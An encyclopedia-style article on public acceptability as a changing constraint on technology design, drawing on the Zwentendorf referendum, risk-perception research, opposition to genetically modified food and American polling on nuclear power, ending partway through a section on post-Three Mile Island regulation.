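# Changing public acceptability as a constraint on technology design

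## What public acceptability is and how it limits a design

A technical design has public acceptability if, at a given time, the public, buyers and the authorities would give it the consent it needs. A design can work exactly as its engineers intended and still lack this consent. It can also lose consent after it is built, even though the machine and its measured dangers have stayed the same. Austria has a complete nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube northwest of Vienna, that has never produced electricity for lack of consent.

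Builders broke ground there in April 1972. In the first half of the 1970s, more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30 percent did not mind either way, according to Bayer's history of how Austria came to reject nuclear power, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. By the middle of 1978 the plant was ready to start, and even the anti-nuclear group PLAGE says it had every permit it needed. But scattered local groups had grown into a national protest movement, and the two large parties no longer agreed. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who wanted the plant to run, put the question to a referendum.

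On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting the plant. *The year 1978*, a page on the plant's website, gives the count that the interior minister read out that evening as 1,606,308 votes against (50.47 percent) and 1,576,839 in favour (49.53 percent). Turnout was 64.1 percent. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The operators kept the reactor on standby until 1985, when the shareholders gave up and began selling the fuel and parts. *After the referendum*, from the same website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion.

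The vote did not make the reactor any more dangerous. Distinguishing four ideas helps to describe what did happen.

### Risk, acceptance and two kinds of acceptability

Technical risk is the probability and size of physical harm, which engineers estimate from accident records, trials or models. In the simplest method, they multiply the yearly probability of each kind of accident by the harm it would cause, then add up the results. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that would kill 100 people adds 0.01 expected deaths per year. This calculation does not account for who would die or whether they had agreed to the hazard.

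Public acceptance is what people actually support, tolerate or buy at a given time, as measured by polls, votes and sales. These measures do not always agree. Bayer notes that polls before the Austrian referendum showed a clear majority in favour of the plant. Turnout partly explains the gap between the polls and the vote. The conservative People's Party told its followers to vote according to conscience, and many people in its strongholds stayed at home. Bayer thinks a good number of them favoured nuclear power. The meaning of "acceptance" has also changed. Researchers who studied the spread of hybrid seed corn in the 1940s used the word for the share of farmers who planted the new seed. Since the 1970s, after the conflicts over nuclear energy, social scientists have used it mainly for attitudes (Zimmer 2026, *Consigning Technology Acceptance to History*).

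Public acceptability depends on public acceptance and on a rule about whose consent counts and how much is enough. At Zwentendorf, the rule was a simple majority of the valid votes cast on one Sunday. Nearly half of the voters said yes, so the plant had a great deal of public acceptance, but it had no public acceptability because it fell short of a majority.

Bayer finds that between the referendum and 1986, opinion moved clearly in favour of starting the plant. The shift may have come late, since a summer 1980 survey of 1,500 people cited by PLAGE still found 52.5 percent against. The ban nevertheless stayed in place, because both large parties held that only another referendum could undo it, and the government's attempt to arrange one failed in March 1985. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended discussion of starting the plant.

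Ethical acceptability is a separate question of whether it is morally justified to impose a technology, whatever people currently think of it. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), Taebi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines social acceptance as a community accepting or merely tolerating a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the moral issues that the technology raises.

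Taebi's main example is a shared repository, a single underground store where several countries would bury their nuclear waste. If a poor country agrees to host it because it needs the money, the repository has public acceptance, but the host's consent comes from an imbalance of economic power. Taebi argues that if consent were the only test, waste would regularly travel from richer countries to poorer ones. A repository can also lack public acceptance when the ethical case for it is strong. This would happen if voters in a rich country that produced much of the waste refused to host it, even though their country had the best rock, the selection process was fair, and one well-chosen site would protect future generations better than a dozen mediocre ones.

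People have also agreed to things without the information they needed to judge them. In a Louisiana case that Taebi takes from Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". It did not tell them that the facility would enrich uranium, and it gave them no numerical estimate of the risk. It also did not consult the people who lived closest to the sites. Better consultation would have fixed many of these problems, though perhaps not all. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that turn used water into drinking water, concludes that even an ideal process of public participation is not enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

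None of this justifies ignoring the public. Taebi holds that people who would bear a risk have a right to know about it, and that they often understand local circumstances better than analysts do. Opposition to a site may well be a sign that the neighbours would bear the risk while a whole region benefits. Taebi objects to treating opposition purely as an obstacle. Zimmer reports that critics have made a similar complaint since the 1970s, that the term "acceptance" implies that agreement is normal and doubt needs correcting. The complaint is fair, because a design's failure for lack of consent does not by itself show whether the public or the engineers had the better judgement.

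### A limit that people set

A design constraint is a condition that a design must meet, however good it is in other ways. Engineers can trade one goal against another, for example by accepting a heavier bridge to get a cheaper one, but they can't trade away a constraint, such as the requirement that the bridge not collapse.

Public acceptability is a constraint because a design that fails it does not get used. In most other respects it differs from a physical constraint such as the strength of steel. A common grade of structural steel starts to deform permanently at a stress of about 250 megapascals. An engineer can look that number up, and it is the same in Vienna and Geneva and will be the same in forty years. Human judgment still affects how engineers use the number, since building codes require them to stay well below the limit and committees choose the margin.

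People decide what is publicly acceptable, and engineers cannot look it up in a table. Thomas Lettang describes in *Technology Acceptance from Above and Below* how West German policy experts, from 1976 onwards, proposed "social compatibility" as a formal criterion for judging technologies and then argued over what it meant. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that people who reject a technology are fundamentally judging the companies and institutions responsible for it. If they are right, an engineer could answer every technical objection and still not get consent. Events in Austria fit this argument at least in part, since opponents at public meetings in 1976 and 1977 attacked the invited experts as representatives of a nuclear lobby.

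Public acceptability also differs from place to place. In the 1978 referendum on the plant, 84.4 percent of voters in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, rejected it, while 59.8 percent in Burgenland, in the far east, approved it. Countries differ just as sharply today. In Switzerland the government and parliament want to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, and the voters will have the final say, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Nuclear power in Switzerland* (2026). In Austria no large party campaigns for nuclear power, and the constitution forbids anyone to put a plant into operation, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* by the House of Austrian History (hdgö). When the former Austrian chancellor Karl Nehammer called nuclear power "stable" and "clean" in September 2026, Vienna's climate councillor called the change of position completely incomprehensible in the press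 release *Czernohorszky ad Nehammer* (APA-OTS, 2026).

Public acceptability can change after engineers have fixed a design. This makes it a moving constraint, a condition whose content or strictness changes during the life of a design. Austria's politicians chose nuclear power in the 1960s, when almost nobody objected, so the engineers had no reason to design for opposition. In a plainer example from farming, the European Union changed its animal welfare law to ban battery cages, the small wire cages in which egg producers kept hens, so hen houses had to meet different requirements. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, use this case to illustrate one of several ways the values behind a design can change. On their reading, lawmakers translated an existing concern for animals into a stricter requirement, which they could have done even if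 Europeans cared no more about animals than before.

### How attitudes reach the designer

Public opinion usually affects an engineer's work indirectly, through rules, refusal to buy, refusal of a site, or withdrawal of funds.

Laws are the most visible way that public acceptability limits a design. Examples are Austria's ban on nuclear power in December 1978 and the European law on hen cages. Shoppers can also limit a design by refusing to buy it. If they avoid an ingredient, food manufacturers may stop ordering it, and the company that developed it has no customers even though the product is legal.

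Public refusal of a site stops one project in one place. Austria had planned a second nuclear plant at Stein/St. Pantaleon, near Linz. Opponents kept public attention on the project until the authorities postponed construction and then dropped the plan. This failure cost far less than Zwentendorf's because the plant was refused before it was built.

A project can lose its funding when investors, owners or governments no longer expect it to go ahead, or no longer want to be associated with it. The 1985 decision by Zwentendorf's shareholders to liquidate is an example, although it followed from the ban. The routes often overlap in this way.

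Long before any vote or sale, designers also guess what the public will accept and drop some options on that basis. They may build something the public later refuses, or abandon something it would have accepted. Mistakes of the second kind are hard to count because the public never gets to judge the abandoned designs. In 1976, Austria's government guessed that critics of nuclear power lacked information, and it organised evenings with experts all over the country. Opponents filled the halls, and the campaign helped their movement grow. An AI system trained only on science and deliberately given no knowledge of people would lack the neighbours and newspapers that human engineers can base their guesses on.

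These routes do not all depend on the same people. In 2007 Rolf Wüstenhagen and colleagues divided the social acceptance of renewable energy into three kinds, a scheme that *Wind Energy The Facts*, a reference work on wind power, calls the triangle model. Socio-political acceptance is acceptance by the general public, policymakers and other key stakeholders. Community acceptance is acceptance by the people near a project, and it depends on whether they trust those in charge and find both the procedure and the division of costs and benefits fair. Market acceptance comes from consumers, from investors and from within firms, according to a summary table in *Extending bioenergy towards smart biomass use*. Roughly speaking, a lack of socio-political acceptance leads to hostile rules, a lack of community acceptance deprives a project of its site, and a lack of market acceptance deprives it of buyers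 and private money.

The scheme explains why the broader public can endorse wind power while local communities oppose wind parks, as in cases Taebi cites. Both views can be sincere because they concern different things. People across the country are judging a kind of technology, and most of them will never live beside a turbine, while local residents are judging particular turbines near their village and who gets paid. A developer needs to know both views, since national figures barely reflect local opinion. In a country of ten million people, if everyone in a host community of 5,000 changed their mind, an accurate national poll would move by only 0.05 percentage points.

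People who live near a project do not always oppose it. The region around Zwentendorf supported the plant in the early 1970s, but the country as a whole eventually rejected it. Bayer reports that support in the referendum rose with distance from nuclear facilities at home and abroad. But industrial centres also tended to vote yes and farming areas no, and Vorarlberg had already fought a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, with its largest newspaper backing the protesters. The vote results don't establish how much of the difference came from distance alone.

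### Three technologies

*Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies*, a review of research on ten controversial technologies, found that nuclear power and genetic modification were among the most studied. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA) became publicly controversial more recently. In all three cases, public attitudes affected what engineers, breeders or drug developers could do, but in different ways.

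A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate electricity. It emits almost no carbon dioxide while it runs, but it produces radioactive waste, and a reactor that loses its cooling can melt and release radioactive material over a wide area.

A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species, to give it traits such as resistance to insects or weedkiller. Farmers have grown these crops commercially since the 1990s, mainly in the Americas, but many European consumers and governments have refused them.

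An mRNA vaccine delivers short-lived genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. This trains the immune system to recognise the virus itself. Regulators first authorised mRNA vaccines in December 2020, against COVID-19, and people have since received billions of doses.

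## Why acceptance can change while technical risk does not

Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant more than seven years before Chernobyl, and no widely known reactor accident had turned them against it during the 1970s. Researchers explain changes like this in several ways. The oldest explanations compare kinds of hazard, and later ones deal with how news spreads and whom people believe.

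### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that societies reach an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of technology by trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should show where that balance lies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for various activities and compared them with the benefit per person in dollars. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electricity supply. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

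These numbers have not held up as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, criticised the relationships Starr derived from the statistics. Death rates are also not a reliable measure of consent, because people may live with a danger they have never heard of or cannot afford to avoid.

The distinction between chosen and imposed risks has lasted better, and it suggests one way acceptance can change. If a government makes a vaccine compulsory, the injection stays the same, but the government now imposes a risk that people used to choose. Some people who would have taken the vaccine willingly may then object.

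### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon asked volunteers to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new a hazard was, whether people took it on voluntarily and whether it could kill many at once. Slovic summarised the work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Many of the ratings rose and fell together. For example, people who considered a hazard uncontrollable usually considered it catastrophic too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines many correlated ratings into a few scores, and found that two scores accounted for much of the pattern.

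One score measured dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed. The other measured unfamiliarity, which was high for new, invisible hazards that cause delayed harm and that scientists do not yet understand well. Nuclear power had one of the highest dread scores, and genetic engineering ranked near the top for unfamiliarity.

Dread was the better predictor of attitudes. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was overall, and the more they wanted strict regulation. In a comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when researchers asked them to, so ignorance of the numbers cannot fully explain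 the gap. They seem to have used "risk" to mean something broader than deaths.

Slovic's scores are averages over many people, which makes the relationships look tidier than they are in any one person's opinions. The scores also record opinions at only one time, so they help explain why nuclear power is more likely to lose support than another technology with the same death rate, but not when it will.

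### Hiding the word "nuclear"

Ordinary polls cannot easily separate dread from mistaken beliefs about danger, because someone who dreads nuclear power may also overestimate how many people it kills. *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the two, in which 1,226 Americans chose how the United States should generate its electricity in 2050.

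In a simple online game, respondents used sliders to set the shares of wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, ordinary coal and coal with carbon capture, which traps a plant's carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports that the mix had to meet all of the country's demand and halve the power sector's emissions. Grist reports that the game showed players how many people might die from pollution or power plant disasters as they adjusted the mix.

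Half of the respondents saw the names of the technologies, while the other half saw only "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on. Both groups saw the same risk figures. Dove (2019) explains in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment* that these included the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident. If the game had shown only average deaths per year, the researchers would have hidden the possibility of a catastrophe from everyone who didn't see the names.

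People who saw the names gave nuclear power a smaller share of the mix than people who did not, by 6.6 percentage points. From this, Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) puts the difference at 40 large reactors and nuclear power's share without dread at just over 25 percent. A drop of 6.6 points from about 25 percent is a cut of roughly a quarter, which does not closely match the 40 percent estimate. The 6.6-point figure is safer to rely on because it is the difference the researchers observed between the two groups.

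Even the people who saw the names chose some nuclear power. Vaishnav therefore objects to leaving it out of energy models entirely on the grounds that the public dislikes it. Grist suggests that if the cheapest plan for cutting emissions called for 100 nuclear plants, planners should count on only 60. If the number of plants were reduced by a quarter instead, they could count on about 75.

Dread may not explain the whole difference. The word "nuclear" may also remind people of long-lived waste, weapons or a company they distrust, which figures for deaths and emissions do not cover. The researchers also hid the names of wind and solar power. Since the shares had to add up to 100 percent, some people may have chosen less nuclear power when the names were shown simply because they liked solar panels.

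A hypothetical choice has other limits. Nobody in the experiment had to pay for the electricity, live near the reactors or listen to a campaign against them. Opposition might be much stronger in a real dispute over a site, or weaker during a winter of power cuts. The experiment showed that people judge the same numbers differently when they know the technology's name, but it did not follow the same people over time or show why a country changes its mind. It also did not show how many reactors the United States would build if dread disappeared. Axios pointed out in 2019 that the main obstacles were the cost of new reactors and competition from cheap gas and renewables.

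The word "nuclear" may also affect how people respond to other technologies, such as fusion. Fusion reactors would join light atoms, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones, but people often call both nuclear. In a 2012 study quoted in *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026), Horlick-Jones and colleagues wrote that the label seemed to prompt an "instantaneous emotional sense of fear".

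### How a small accident can have large effects

Opinion often changes after people hear about an event. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) explained this by proposing that people and institutions strengthen or weaken information about a hazard as they pass it on, interpret it and act on it. Their main example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. They judged that the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much.

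The process starts with an event and information about it, called signals. Most people have no direct experience of a reactor accident, so they depend on scientists, officials, journalists, activists and friends, who all select facts and add their own interpretation. Public concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, and when the story is dramatic or brings to mind a strong image such as a mushroom cloud. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.

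The selection of which risks the public hears about can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because Americans were worried about contamination in both. It knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure, but the public heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from air.

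Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain. The message changed as it travelled, and the risk became more prominent.

People treat an accident as evidence about how well a technology is understood and controlled. A train crash can kill many passengers without changing the public's view of railways, because people think they understand how trains fail. After a small reactor accident, they may conclude that the operators do not understand or control the technology and that worse accidents will follow. Kasperson and colleagues call what an event suggests about future risk its signal value, which has little to do with the number of deaths.

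Finally, people act on their conclusions by protesting, refusing to buy a product or demanding new rules, and these reactions have further consequences. After Three Mile Island, regulation became stricter, operators ran reactors less and opposition to nuclear power grew. The effects can also reach companies that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French producers expected to gain customers, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25 percent.

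Some responses to a risk change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. According to Kasperson and colleagues, shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest stages of operation, so some measures meant to reassure the public may have made an accident more likely.

The same process can also make people less worried than the evidence warrants. The examples from 1988 include smoking, radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground) and driving without a seat belt. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) still presented amplification and attenuation as two sides of one process.

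Evidence from the Fukushima disaster fits this account fairly well. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at a Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who analysed polls of nearly 25,000 people in 42 countries. Acceptance of nuclear energy fell overall, and the decrease was related to each country's distance from Fukushima, its existing nuclear plants and its government's control of the media. Technical risk alone does not easily explain these differences, since a European reactor's chance of failing did not depend on its distance from Japan or the freedom of the local press.

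The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. Researchers can call a strong public reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this. They called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and did not know whether it would ever predict which events cause an uproar.

### Trust and party loyalty

People respond differently to the same information depending on how much they trust its source. Kasperson and colleagues expected a press release from the nuclear industry to carry much less weight than a statement by an independent scientist. Reassurance from a distrusted official can even backfire. If a regulator says a contaminant in the water is a small risk compared with others, residents may conclude that the regulator doesn't care about them. A scandal or a cover-up can therefore reduce support for a technology even if the equipment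 is working as well as before.

A separate effect of trust is harder to show. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) summarises an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that people who oppose genetically modified food consistently trust institutions less. In the paper's own survey, however, trust no longer predicted support for restrictions after controlling for how risky people thought the food was. Perhaps distrust makes people think the food is dangerous and so want restrictions. But people who already dislike the food may also come to distrust whoever sells it, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

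Party loyalty can change opinion without any new information about a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues expected views to polarise once a risk became an issue in a political campaign, and then to stay fixed even when people met conflicting evidence. Before the Austrian vote, Chancellor Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no that had nothing to do with reactors.

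Politics does not divide people over every technology, and where it does, the divide can be unexpected. Scott and colleagues found little connection between political ideology and opinions on genetically modified food in the United States. *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* (2023), a survey, found that liberals thought the benefits of nuclear energy outweighed its risks but did not want continued investment in it, while conservatives wanted the investment but did not think the benefits outweighed the risks. Support for investment was uncorrelated with how safe people believed nuclear energy to be. If that is right, convincing Poles that reactors were safe might not have won much more support for building them.

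### Opposition regardless of risks and benefits

Some people say that no evidence about risks would change their minds. In summer 2013, Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. They recruited 1,022 people matched to the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Respondents said whether they opposed the practice and whether they agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

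The researchers set aside 56 people who gave contradictory answers. Of the rest, 64 percent were opponents, and 71 percent of those opponents agreed with the statement about prohibition. The researchers called this group absolutists. They made up about 46 percent of everyone whose answers could be classified.

The researchers thought disgust was one source of this opposition. They described people eating modified food, such as a woman eating a tomato with added genes that kept it fresh for longer, and asked respondents to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. In a separate pilot study with 355 online workers, some people read ten arguments for genetically modified food before answering the questions about prohibition, and others read them afterwards. Absolutists made up 29 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other, a difference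 small enough to be due to chance.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a very different conclusion. They found that even among absolutists, the people who wanted the strictest rules were those who thought the food was most harmful. Disgust no longer significantly predicted support for rules once they accounted for perceived harm and anger. Perceived harm predicted that support somewhat better among absolutists than among other opponents, although absolutists are supposed to ignore consequences. Gray and Schein think the problem is the question used to identify absolutists. Respondents who believed that modified food causes cancer had to imagine a version with great benefits and hardly any risk, and they may not believe such a food could exist.

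The original researchers rejected this criticism. Other psychologists have questioned whether the emotion is disgust, and found worry and suspicion instead. The data cannot show whether people oppose the food because they believe it is harmful or come to believe this after opposing it. Gray and Schein are probably right that many absolutists care about consequences, but they also accept that people's ideas of harm can resist evidence. Either way, another safety trial might not change many minds.

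Later surveys have found similar answers elsewhere. For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents, 93.1 percent in France, 87.4 percent in Germany and 81.3 percent in the United States said that risks and benefits made no difference. The survey used the same kind of question as the earlier work, so it does not resolve Gray and Schein's objection.

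In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, an independent German team (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) tested supporters for absolutism as well as opponents. They gave 636 people three absolutist statements, with the wording reversed for supporters. One statement for supporters was that genetic engineering should be allowed however great its risks. Opponents agreed with 2.29 of the three statements on average. Supporters were less absolutist but still agreed with 1.42, or nearly half. Opponents held their views more strongly, but the gap in absolutism remained when the researchers compared moderate opponents with moderate supporters.

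"Absolute" is probably too strong a word for this opposition. Scott and colleagues note that modified maize and soybeans are in many packaged American foods, so many opponents must be eating them, though perhaps without knowing it. Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported in a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition responded to arguments that directly addressed people's moral objections. This suggests that opponents can change their minds, but that safety data may not be the way to persuade them.

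### What death rates leave out

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, objected to the view that experts know the real risk while the public reacts to something else. He criticised the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and would change their minds if experts gave them the facts, which critics call the deficit model. The Austrian government's evenings with experts in 1976 rested on the same assumption.

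Wynne's best-known case comes from Cumbria, a region of hill farms in northwest England. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl there, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks. Their scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does, but in Cumbria's acid, peaty soil the grass kept absorbing it, and the sheep kept eating the grass. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

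The farmers knew things that the scientists did not. When the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a soil treatment, farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would do badly in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor caught fire in 1957, and they remembered how secretive officials had been about the fire. The farmers were not right about everything, but it was reasonable for them to consider the experts' record when deciding how much to believe them.

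Wynne and others hold that lay people often judge real features of a technology that a death rate omits. One is control, since people who live near a reactor cannot reduce their risk the way a driver can by slowing down in the rain. Another is fairness. Two factories might each be expected to cause one death in a century, but one might spread the risk over all its customers while the other puts it on a single village that gets nothing in return. An institution's record also matters. If a company has hidden leaks, people have good reason to doubt its current safety figures, so distrust can be a judgment about physical risk too.

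Kasperson and colleagues thought that the technical concept of risk was too narrow to guide policy, and that a strong public reaction could correct an assessment that had left out important consequences. But their examples of smoking and radon show that the public can also worry far too little. Concerns about fairness also cannot justify a factual belief that the evidence contradicts, such as the belief that the genetically modified foods now on sale are more toxic than ordinary ones.

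On this view, the word "nuclear" could have either misled or informed people in the experiment with hidden names. Those who chose less nuclear power made a mistake if the word brought to mind only mushroom clouds. But if it reminded them that utilities have played down accidents or that nobody has agreed where to put the waste, they used relevant information that the other group lacked. The 6.6-point difference probably reflects some of both, and the experiment can't show how much of each.

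### Accidents as evidence

Accidents complicate the claim that acceptance changes while technical risk stays the same. Engineers can only estimate the true probability of a reactor accident, and an accident is evidence that their estimate was too low.

Suppose engineers say a reactor will have a serious accident once in 20,000 years of operation, and critics say once in 1,000. A citizen thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the engineers are right. After the world's reactors have run for a combined 500 years, there has been at least one serious accident. The chance of this was about 2.5 percent if the engineers are right and 39 percent if the critics are. By Bayes' rule, the citizen's confidence in the engineers should fall from 90 percent to about 36 percent. The citizen has lost faith in reactors without any dread, panic or misleading headlines, because the best estimate of their risk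 has risen even though the reactors are the same as before.

An accident should change the risk estimate for other machines more when they are similar to the one that failed. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with a known tendency to become unstable at low power, so its explosion was weaker evidence about Western reactors than an accident at a Western plant would have been. A failure of management or regulation may be relevant to more machines than a faulty valve.

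Public acceptance is therefore only partly independent of technical risk. The Austrian vote and the experiment with hidden names are good evidence that people can refuse a technology for reasons other than its estimated death toll. The polls after Fukushima suggest that a distant accident can reduce support more in some countries than in others for reasons unrelated to their own reactors. But perceived harm was the best predictor of opposition to genetically modified food, and people are right to revise their views after an accident. Nobody has worked out how much of a typical change in opinion comes from new evidence about danger, and the share probably differs a good deal between technologies. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that only some of the causes of opposition to nuclear power are specific to it, and that the strength of the opposition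 varies with place and time.

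## Nuclear power: how opposition and new rules changed reactors

Of the 94 power reactors in the United States, 85 started up in the 1970s or 1980s, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Americans' answers to pollsters about nuclear power have changed considerably over the past thirty years, even though the country has been running largely the same reactors.

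### American opinion since 1994

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports a March 2025 poll alongside answers to the same question since 1994, when 57 percent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy to provide electricity. By 2001 Americans were about evenly split. Support rose to a record 62 percent in 2010, and supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, so the 2011 Fukushima disaster did not turn most Americans against nuclear power. A majority opposed it in 2016, although there was no major reactor accident that year. By 2025 support had risen back to 61 percent.

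Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that in March 2026, 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share so far, but 53 percent would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area. Among those who wanted more emphasis, 71 percent would favour a local plant, so only about a third of all Americans both wanted more emphasis on nuclear power and would favour a plant nearby. Local opposition has still weakened since 2001–2007, when opponents of a local plant outnumbered supporters by 13 to 29 points, compared with 8 points in 2026.

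People who live near a reactor tend to be more positive about nuclear energy. *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a page by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, cites a 2022 Bisconti Research survey in which 88 percent of people near American plants had a favourable opinion of nuclear energy, against 77 percent of the general public. But some of those neighbours work at the plant or moved to the area knowing it was there, so this result is a poor guide to how a town without a reactor would respond to a proposal for one.

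The main American polls agree that support has risen, but they ask different questions and find different levels.

| Pollster | What people judged | Earlier share in favour | Latest share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 57% (1994) | 61% (2025) |
| Gallup | More emphasis on nuclear power | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Building more nuclear plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
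| Bisconti Research | Using nuclear energy for electricity | about half (1980s and 1990s) | about three-quarters (2024) |

Bisconti's question has almost the same wording as the one from 1994, yet its latest result is more than ten points higher. Bisconti surveys people online, while Gallup surveys them by telephone, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing results only within each series is safer. Even then, small changes can be due to chance, since Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of ±4 points for a sample of 1,000.

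### Why support rose

Gallup suggests that energy prices affect support for nuclear power. Petrol was relatively cheap in 2016, when support was at its lowest, and inflation was high after 2021, when support began to recover. The later years fit this explanation less well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, while support kept growing.

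Supporters most often cite climate change as their reason. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40 percent of those who wanted more plants said their main reason was that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon. However, support for solar and wind power fell by more than ten points between 2020 and 2025, when it should have grown if rising concern about the climate had caused the increase in support for nuclear power. Republicans accounted for most of that fall, so concern about the climate may still explain much of the change among Democrats.

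Data centres for artificial intelligence need so much electricity that technology companies have started to pay for nuclear power. Microsoft, for example, agreed in September 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarts it. Such deals probably came too late to be the main cause of the rise in public support, because support for new plants had already reached 57 percent in 2023.

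Pew Research Center found that support for nuclear power grew by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, although party loyalty alone should push the two groups apart. The gap between the parties is smaller for nuclear power than for any other energy source in the survey. Politicians in both parties now want to expand nuclear power, so voters rarely hear their own side attack it, which may have helped support grow among both groups. The polls can't show whether politicians shaped voters' views or followed them.

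Americans also seem less afraid of nuclear power. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, while cost remains a primary concern. In the same survey, 81 percent thought it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. That figure probably overstates support for nuclear power itself, since the question also mentioned wind and solar, which are more popular, and affordability, which almost everyone wants.

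Greater public support has not yet led to many new reactors. Only three have started operating in the United States in the past decade, while eight have closed. Construction cost is a large part of the reason, and some of that cost comes from rules regulators wrote in the 1970s and 1980s.

### From accidents to rules to hardware

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open, letting water escape. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Other instruments led them to believe that the reactor held too much water, so they reduced the emergency flow of cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

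The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued a long list of changes the following year. Owners had to install instruments that detect whether the valve is actually open and displays that show how close the cooling water is to boiling, and they had to put an adviser with engineering training on every shift. Each requirement addressed a specific fault that investigators had found, and engineers would have had good reason to correct it even if the public had never heard of the accident.

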